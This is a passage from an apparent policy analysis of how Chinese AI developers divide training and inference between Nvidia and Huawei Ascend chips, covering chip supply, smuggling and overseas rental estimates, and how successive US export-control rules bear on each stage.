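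Reinforcement learning also links a state's deployment capacity to its ability to improve models. A fleet sized for the busiest hour, like that of the national chat service described earlier, is half idle on average, and the idle chips could generate rollouts or synthetic data. But a state with too few chips for its users has to take capacity from them to train its next model.

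## Which chips Chinese developers use for each stage

China is the main real-world example of a competitor short of frontier chips. Its leading developers still appear to train their most important models on Nvidia hardware, some of it smuggled or rented abroad, while they move the serving of users to Huawei's Ascend chips. This is roughly the division one would expect from the argument. But the Ascend chips now serving users are new designs, so their success is weak evidence that older chips such as the V100 or A100 could do the same work. Huawei also cannot make enough Ascend chips.

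### The record for each developer

Chinese companies publish little about their hardware, and some of the best detail comes from a leak. In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript later circulated online. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) checks the transcript's technical claims, and those of other Chinese companies, against public data and his own engineering estimates.

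In the next table, "disclosed" marks a company's own statement, "reported" an account by journalists or researchers, and "estimated" an analyst's inference.

| Developer | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s (disclosed); part of V4's training on Ascends (reported) | V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950DTs (disclosed) |
| Moonshot | Nvidia chips for its main runs (estimated); computing power abroad (reported) | Unclear |
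| Alibaba | Reinforcement learning for a coding model on over 3,000 GPUs (disclosed); Nvidia servers rented abroad, stage unclear (reported) | Unclear |
| ByteDance | Unclear | Nearly 10,000 GPUs in a system that splits decode (disclosed) |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascends (disclosed) | Unclear |
| Meituan | LongCat 2.0 on over 50,000 domestic chips (disclosed), probably of the Ascend 910B class (estimated) | Unclear |

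Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, but Huawei did not specify which stage. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham thinks that number could handle the company's current inference and much of its later training, such as generating rollouts and synthetic data. He finds no evidence that they did the pre-training. Researchers have also found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), although US rules bar the sale of those chips to China.

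### From a failed training run to a live service

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip plans. Epoch cites this as an example of the weakness of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software.

DeepSeek then adapted much of its own software to Ascend. It optimised V4 for the chips before releasing a preview in April 2026. On 30 September it published Ascend versions of its programs for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes this as a trade in which Huawei needs a leading laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek needs more computing power than it can buy. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on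 Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

On 1 December DeepSeek released the inference code it uses in production on Ascend, with figures from its live service. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, gives these for V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950DT:

- an average prompt of 98,440 tokens, 97.2 percent of which came from the cache;
- a median wait of 0.28 seconds for the first token;
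- 138 tokens a second for each user;
- 26,030 new tokens a second per chip in prefill at full load;
- about 118 yuan of revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices.

*DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the figures cover only two hours. DeepSeek describes the traffic as large-scale but has not said what share of its total traffic this is.

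The prefill figure is good for a chip of this kind. With 8 billion active parameters per token read, 26,030 tokens take about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or 42 percent of what the Ascend can do in a second with 8-bit numbers. By the same calculation, the H100s that LMSYS tested in 2025 on an earlier DeepSeek model each did about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. DeepSeek had newer software and a different model, so the similar rates don't show that the chips are equal.

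At seven yuan to the dollar, 118 yuan is about $17. Epoch assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000, so revenue at that rate would cover the chip's price in about 50 days, before electricity, staff and other expenses.

DeepSeek's experience gives qualified support to premise 4, on reliability and integration. DeepSeek built a fast service without frontier chips, but even with one of China's best engineering teams, it needed the chip maker's help and more than a year after the failure with R2. Other developers can now reuse the code, which should make the next deployment on the same chips much easier.

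### Two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two main versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, and the 950DT is for decode and training. The table's figures for the 950s are Epoch's, and its speed for the 910C is derived from Epoch's estimate that the chip is equivalent to 0.76 H100s.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed, 8-bit numbers (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
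|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 1,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 |

The newest Ascend, the 950, is slower on paper than the 910C. Huawei made the processor smaller, probably because SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer it depends on, produces fewer defective chips that way. But the 950 can calculate in the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses, while the 910C has to convert those numbers to integers. Cunningham estimates that the 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT.

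By the roofline rule, a 950PR decodes for a single user at 40 percent of the 950DT's speed. With 8-bit weights, memory bandwidth limits decoding on a 950DT at batches of up to 125 requests, and on a 950PR at batches of up to about 310. An operator who used the 950PR for decode would waste much of its arithmetic capacity.

Scarcity explains Huawei's division between the 950PR and the 950DT as much as engineering does. Epoch infers from a photograph that the 950PR uses memory closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type that China makes in quantity, which leaves the scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT. This is uncertain, because Shan and Patel, who tested a 950PR, list its memory as HBM. They also found many variants of both chips, because only some processors and memory stacks meet the full specification and Huawei pairs the weaker ones with each other instead of discarding them.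 Operators need not follow Huawei's division. DeepSeek's prefill figure, for example, comes from a 950DT system.

The gap with Nvidia depends on the stage. Cunningham compares the 950DT with the GB300, Nvidia's best Blackwell product:

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Arithmetic speed in the same number format | about 5 |
| Inference output | 2.9 to 3.3 |
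| Training output | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows come from his model, not from measurements, and the training estimate depends heavily on how often large Ascend clusters fail. Still, the order agrees with the earlier analysis of what each stage requires. He also estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300. If that is right, premise 2 holds well for new Chinese chips, but old ones lack the 950DT's bandwidth and low-precision number formats.

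### Training on Chinese chips

The best evidence that domestic chips can pre-train a large model is LongCat 2.0, from the delivery and local services company Meituan. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, activates about 48 billion of them for each token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham estimates its training compute at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times DeepSeek-V3's.

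Meituan has not named the chips, but it said they had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. That rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham infers a chip like the 910B with 64 GB of memory, which would perform close to an A100. If the chips reached 30 percent of their rated speed, as Huawei reports for Pangu Ultra, 50,000 of them would need about a month.

Meituan divided the model and data in six ways and grouped the chips into pods of up to 48 machines, which it says raised throughput by about 30 percent. It also says it finished the run without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. But it has not published how long the run took, the chips' utilisation or the failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much time it lost.

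LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Its developer probably trained this competent large model on chips no better than A100s, which is good evidence against a strict reading of premise 1. But GPT-6 Astra took more than 90 times as much compute.

Some Western commentators call Moonshot's Kimi K3 a frontier-class model, yet Cunningham estimates that its pre-training used only 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fortieth of Astra's. If both are right, a developer can stay near the frontier without matching the largest training runs. The estimate is uncertain because Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used and Cunningham substituted LongCat's figure. Chinese developers may also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. American companies are trying to stop this.

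Huawei hopes to offset its weaker chips with larger systems. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, can connect 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks. All the chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed at once. Huawei cannot provide that for thousands of chips, so distant ones share slower routes and the software has to keep most traffic between nearby chips. Epoch considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, but it has too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that they make up for the weaker chips.

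### The largest Chinese sites

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI, 2026).

Cottier and Bye started with satellite images. The type, size and number of cooling units on a roof show how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four buildings had the dense cooling that AI servers need, enough for 286 megawatts. Vapour above the cooling towers and coloured traces from moving fans suggested that three of the buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. On that assumption, they estimated that the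 buildings held 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The comparison also changes quickly. Using Epoch AI's later figure for Colossus 2, from 27 November, Horinger has about 5.5 percent as much capacity, and less than 10 percent even at the top of the interval. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

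At 30 percent of their rated speed, Horinger's chips would need about 15 months to train a model of Astra's size, even without interruptions. Cunningham assumes that large Ascend clusters make progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time, so the run would take between 20 months and three years. China's best sites could therefore easily repeat a training run like LongCat's but could not keep up with the largest American runs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

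DeepSeek reportedly plans its own site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. Several outlets repeated the number in September 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) attributes it to people familiar with the plan, and *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication 电脑商情在线, names Bloomberg as the origin. The coverage therefore amounts to a single report based on unnamed sources.

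DeepSeek does not currently intend to train models on its planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips, although Huawei designed them for training too, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). Delivery could take more than a year. Together, the chips would have the arithmetic speed of about 80,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 190,000, so using them for inference makes sense.

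### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Epoch's estimate starts from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
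| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

By Epoch's conversion rates, chips with foreign memory supply about two fifths of the year's new Ascend computing power. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls tightened in December 2024, and Epoch expects that reserve to run out in 2026. The 910C also depends on foreign processor dies. SemiAnalysis calculated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had supplied 2.9 million of the dies used in the 910B and 910C. Much of the nominally domestic computing power at a site like Horinger therefore relies on foreign parts that China could not easily replace.

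Processors now seem to be less of a constraint. An earlier SemiAnalysis forecast suggested that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Memory production should grow, and Epoch projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would still be near the earlier figure of 1 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips will deliver much more computing power per gigabyte by then.

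Huawei is in a better position for decode. Measured by memory bandwidth, its 2026 output equals about 1.15 million H100s. But the 950DT, the version best suited to decode, accounts for only 320,000 units, and DeepSeek's reported order would take half of them. DeepSeek already limits its V4-Pro service because it is short of high-end chips, and it expects to cut the price sharply once the new Ascend systems arrive in volume. DeepSeek is a leading Chinese developer that can run its best model well but lacks the chips to run enough of it, which is fairly direct evidence against premise 3.

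### Nvidia chips from smugglers and foreign data centres

China would have far less computing power without Nvidia. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is an extrapolation, but its *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites evidence of nearly 300,000 from indictments and investigative reporting alone. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the ratio of power to computing in OpenAI's fleet, though SemiAnalysis's estimate may include chips that arrived in 2026.

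Trade records partly support both estimates. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures never match exactly, and many servers contain no AI chips. Nanos and colleagues answer that recent shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a server, a price that only AI servers reach.

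Smuggled chips appear to matter more for training than for inference. The US think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that they provided 10 percent (range 1 to 40) of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 and 6 percent (range 1 to 30) of the inference capacity. The ranges are so wide that the difference is only suggestive.

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips outside China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese customers, according to Grunewald. A CBS News investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners.

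Nobody outside the industry knows how much compute China rents in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a 2026 post, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower end fits better with other evidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two totals that include foreign cloud services, 2.7 million from counting chips and 2.8 million from estimating demand. The demand estimate is less certain, and its author describes much of it as guesswork. If about two million are in China, as Epoch's figures imply, about 700,000 are abroad.

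This access is now at risk because a US rule of November 2026 restricts it. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Cunningham's estimates make such a delay plausible. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days on the same number of GB300s. But he thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a new model, since developers also run many experiments. All of this work would then occupy the Ascend cluster for at least eight months. Moonshot would also have to obtain the chips, which amount to about a sixth of Huawei's 950DT output for 2026.

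If Moonshot is right, losing frontier chips would slow its training without ending it. Premise 1 would then be more about how quickly a state can produce new models than about whether it can.

### Inference on Ascend, training on Nvidia

Several Chinese analysts accept that frontier training will remain difficult but argue that deployment can grow anyway. Tao (2026) interviewed some of them for the state-run Global Times in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, thinks the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time", partly because large training clusters cost so much. But he expects China to match or outdo the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, says Ascend chips and those of Cambricon, another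 Chinese designer, can already handle many inference tasks.

According to brokers' research summarised in *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网, moving a company's live service to Ascend chips frees its Nvidia GPUs for developing models. The brokers describe this as two tracks, with inference on Ascend and training on GPUs.

That supports premise 5 in one respect, since a developer can assign different chips to each stage. But the stages are not independent, because each Ascend that serves users frees some Nvidia capacity for training. This extends Somala's point about the H20 to domestic chips. Access to Nvidia chips also affects demand for Ascends. Ma Jihua, another analyst Tao interviewed, points out that companies that had planned to use Nvidia's H200 for inference must now revise their plans, and they will compete for the same Ascends.

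Xiang's optimism is reasonable for ordinary use. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. By the earlier fleet calculation, basic chat for that many daily users would take about 140,000 H100s, equivalent to less than a fifth of Huawei's 2026 output. That year's output could run nearly nine million coding agents with 25,000-token prompts, or about one for every 80 of those users. The number would be lower if Huawei's software keeps the chips below their rated performance.

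## What US export controls do to training and to deployment

Chinese developers split their work between Nvidia and Huawei chips partly because of US export rules. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, has restricted AI chips based on their arithmetic speed, the speed of their links to other chips and, later, their memory speed. Most of the rules are based on arithmetic speed, so they restrict training and prefill more than decode. None of them sets separate limits for training and inference.

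| Date | What the US government measured | Nvidia chips that fit | Work restricted most |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Links between chips, together with arithmetic speed | A800, H800 | Training |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic speed, in total and per area of silicon | H20 | Training and prefill |
| December 2024 | Bandwidth of memory sold separately | Not applicable | Chinese chipmaking, for both stages |
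| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth and links | RTX 6000D | Decode |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and number of chips | H200, with a licence | Both stages |
| November 2026 | Total arithmetic speed rented from a data centre | Not applicable | Both stages, at large scale |

### From link speed to arithmetic speed

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was at least 4,800. The V100 met neither condition, while the A100 met both, with links of 600 GB/s and a product of 312 × 16 = 4,992.

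A limit on the bandwidth of links between chips mainly affects training. To keep selling, Nvidia had to reduce either arithmetic speed or link bandwidth, but not both. Its A800 and H800 kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but had slower links, at 400 GB/s. The limit achieved little, since DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, dropped the link limit and set limits on two other quantities:

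total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

If a chip can calculate in several formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China, or in some cases advance notice to BIS, if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6;
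- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2.

Without the density limits, a supplier could sell small, fast chips that each stayed below the main TPP limit, and the buyer could use more of them.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Above the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 0.9 | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
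| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 | Yes |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 limit, and its density is just under 3.2. Nvidia clearly designed it around the BIS rule. The rule was strict for training but left a large gap for inference because it did not limit memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could keep the H20 well suited to decode.

### Memory controls and the H20's ban

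BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added HBM to the control list. An HBM stack needs a licence if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre, and every stack in production at the time exceeded that limit. The rule also covers memory from foreign makers, which is essential because South Korean companies make most HBM.

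This control targeted chips that China makes for itself, whether for training or deployment. It probably limits deployment on Chinese-made hardware more than any other US rule, because the supply of HBM determines how many of its best Ascend chips Huawei can build.

But the control doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which carries six stacks of HBM. It sold roughly 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, some of them before the December 2024 rule. They contained about 9 million stacks, nearly as many as the 10 million that Chinese firms had stockpiled for their own chips.

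On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion. It was the first time the government had restricted a finished chip for a property that matters mainly in decode. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rules. Reuters reported that this chip, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory and had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just below a new limit of 1,400 GB/s.

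The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the reversal by arguing that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. The licence requirement stayed in place, so the US government could stop the sales again without writing a new rule.

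### Case-by-case licences for the H200

A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January changed how BIS handles applications to sell somewhat better chips. BIS previously presumed it would refuse these applications, but now reviews them case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Blackwell and Rubin chips exceed both limits.

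The H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed of the original H20 but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The policy therefore offers China a much larger improvement in training and prefill than in decode.

An applicant must meet several conditions:

- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from them.
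- An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen remote users, and no military or military-intelligence user may have access.

The quantity cap is based on American sales from the product's launch to the date of the application, so it will grow little once American buyers move on to newer chips.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the policy is paired with a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. The government uses the tariff to collect the 25 percent share of revenue that President Trump announced in December 2025. The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users inside China and Macau. BIS still applies a presumption of denial if a Chinese company wants to install the same chips in another country, such as Malaysia.

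### What sales at the cap would add

In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, assumes that American customers bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs in the previous year, which would cap sales to China at about 890,000 chips. It concludes that sales at this cap would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline, and its inference capacity by even more because of the chips' memory.

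The estimate depends on BIS approving every application, Nvidia and AMD making enough chips, and Chinese buyers being free to take them all. It also depends heavily on the baseline. An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so if all 890,000 chips were H200s, a rise of more than 250 percent would imply a baseline below 360,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China already had about two million at the end of 2025, so IAPS must have left out most of these, perhaps by counting only the chips it expected China to produce during the year. Against a baseline of two million, the increase would be about 45 percent.

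That would still be a large gain. The H200s would add slightly more arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth than all the Ascends that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. If one developer had all the H200s in a well-connected cluster and ran them at 35 percent of their rated speed, they could do the arithmetic for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in five weeks.

IAPS also calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. This is plausible for short chats, since the earlier fleet formula gives 500 million daily users for 100,000 H100s. At OpenAI's actual ratio of computing power to users, 100,000 H100-equivalents would serve only about 115 million users.

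The brief also says that 280,000 H200s would have brought DeepSeek's computing capacity up to that of the Colossus 2 data centre in March 2026. By late November, Colossus 2 had more than five times that capacity.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. A licence requirement already applied to advanced chips destined for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever they operated. BIS confirmed this in guidance described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the exception for cloud services to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover the supply of computing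 power over a network. BIS repeated that position in 2014.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows the exception. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider applications case by case.

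A significant volume means an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, either at one data centre or across a linked group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that sites are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The next table converts the threshold into a number of chips, using Rubin's 4-bit training speed because it gives a higher TPP than the 16-bit speed.

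| Chip | TPP | Chips within the threshold | Their combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 4,900 |
| H100 | 15,824 | about 760 | 2,540 |
| H200 | 15,824 | about 760 | 3,640 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | about 85 | 1,650 |

The threshold still lets a Chinese company rent enough compute to repeat the best Chinese training run of 2024, but not enough to approach the frontier. At 35 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would need almost five months to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and more than a century to pre-train a model of Astra's size.

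The threshold also limits inference, but less tightly. By the fleet formula, 760 H100s could provide basic chat for nearly four million daily users or run about 7,600 coding agents with 25,000-token prompts. BIS counts arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, so a Chinese customer can get three times as much bandwidth within the threshold by renting A100s instead of Rubins. This gives such customers a reason to use old chips for decode.

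Splitting a service among many sites is also easier than splitting a training run. Basic chat for 100 million daily users would take about 26 data centres with 760 H100s each. If each site ran its own copies of the model and served its own region, the sites might not count as linked. In a training run, the same sites would have to exchange updates, so they would look much more like a single system. A service that routed requests to whichever site was free would also risk having its sites count as linked, though much depends on how BIS interprets the definition.

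According to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's news summary of that firm's research, Chinese laboratories may respond by training at home and running inference overseas. This reverses the usual idea that a country short of chips will obtain its models elsewhere and run them on old hardware at home. The prediction is reasonable because large rented clusters are now hard to get, and January's policy allows H200s into China but not into Chinese companies' foreign data centres. But training at home still requires good chips, and DeepSeek does not intend to use its planned Ascend cluster for training.

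Data centres that already supply more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future shipments. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business already delayed or cancelled because of the rule.

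### Which old chips the rules miss

The V100 falls below the 2023 limits, so the November 2026 rule does not cover it. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule covers only chips above the limits, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. A foreign data centre could therefore rent any number of V100s to a Chinese company without a licence under the rule.

The H20 is below the same limits, so the November rule does not appear to cover it either, even though the government's 2025 instruction to Nvidia requires a licence to send one to China. If BIS did count H20s, about 5,000 would fit within the 12 million threshold, and together they would have eight times the memory bandwidth of 760 H100s. The gap matters less than these figures suggest, because Nvidia sold nearly all its H20s to customers in China rather than to data centres elsewhere.

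Other controls can still apply to old chips. BIS restricts sales to military users and to companies on its Entity List, a blacklist. The October 2022 rule also requires a licence for parts of any Chinese supercomputer that reaches 100 petaFLOP/s (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers within about 1,180 cubic metres. Roughly 12,800 V100s would reach that speed. The 16,200 V100s needed to train DeepSeek-V3 in 54 days would exceed the threshold if they fitted into that space, but the same chips spread across several cities to serve users would not. In this case, the rule in effect treats training more strictly than inference.

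### Training, inference and model weights in the legal text

The November rule's summary describes it as a way to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models, but its background section refers to computing power for the "training or running" of such models. The licence requirement depends on who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, so a chatbot service and a training run of the same size need the same licence. BIS (2026) describes the purpose simply as bringing remote access into line with the controls on chip shipments.

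The controls exempt only one type of work: commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. The exemption covers both training and running them. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have large recommender systems, and a data centre may find it hard to confirm that a customer uses its chips for nothing else.

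The rule also removes a control on trained models. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Astra, at 9.4 × 10²⁶, would have been well above that threshold. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the formal repeal changes little in practice. Stealing weights is still a crime, but US export rules now restrict the hardware for running a closed frontier model more directly than the model itself.

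The conditions for H200 licences still include one control on model weights. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on weights trained on those chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. On a plain reading, a Chinese developer that rented licensed H200s could not publish an open model trained on them, though it could use them to serve a model trained elsewhere. This is the clearest case in the recent rules of training being treated more strictly than deployment, but the condition would be hard to enforce inside China.

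### What to control next

Somala and the Institute for Progress want export rules to account for a chip's value for inference, including its memory bandwidth. The H20 is their best evidence, because a limit on arithmetic speed alone did not stop its sale. The government's 2025 instruction did restrict bandwidth, but a limit in the main control list would be harder to reverse quietly and would also cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

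A limit on each chip's bandwidth makes inference more expensive without stopping it, because decode is easy to divide among weaker chips. Three RTX 6000Ds, for example, have slightly more combined bandwidth than one H20. Huawei can also supply bandwidth. But the limit would probably slow deployment more than it would if chips were this easy to substitute, because very large models don't fit on one or two RTX 6000Ds and China is short of HBM.

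Hsu's proposal to control large clusters and military uses instead of individual chips fits the evidence on pre-training and would spare ordinary commercial buyers. The November threshold already works similarly for data centres outside China.

This policy would be much harder to apply inside China. IAPS argues that American exporters cannot confirm where chips go after delivery, who uses them or for what. A buyer could order chips in small lots and combine them later. Satellite images can reveal the largest sites, as Epoch AI's study of Horinger demonstrated, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or running one. By then the chips would already be in China, and the United States could only refuse to send more. The policy would also barely affect deployment or the parts of reinforcement learning that run on scattered chips.

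Supporters of selling older chips, including Lutnick, want Chinese developers to keep writing software for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia would earn money for research, Huawei would lose customers who help it find faults, and the United States could threaten to cut off supply. Moonshot reportedly fears that losing overseas chips would double the time between its major releases, which suggests that dependence gives the United States leverage.

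A memory shortage, rather than weak demand, limits Huawei's output. While that shortage lasts, each H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's computing power rather than displacing an Ascend chip. Each time the US cuts off sales, it also weakens its own leverage by giving developers another reason to adapt their software to Ascend, as DeepSeek has done. The case for selling older chips would be stronger if Huawei could meet demand, since American sales would then take business from it.

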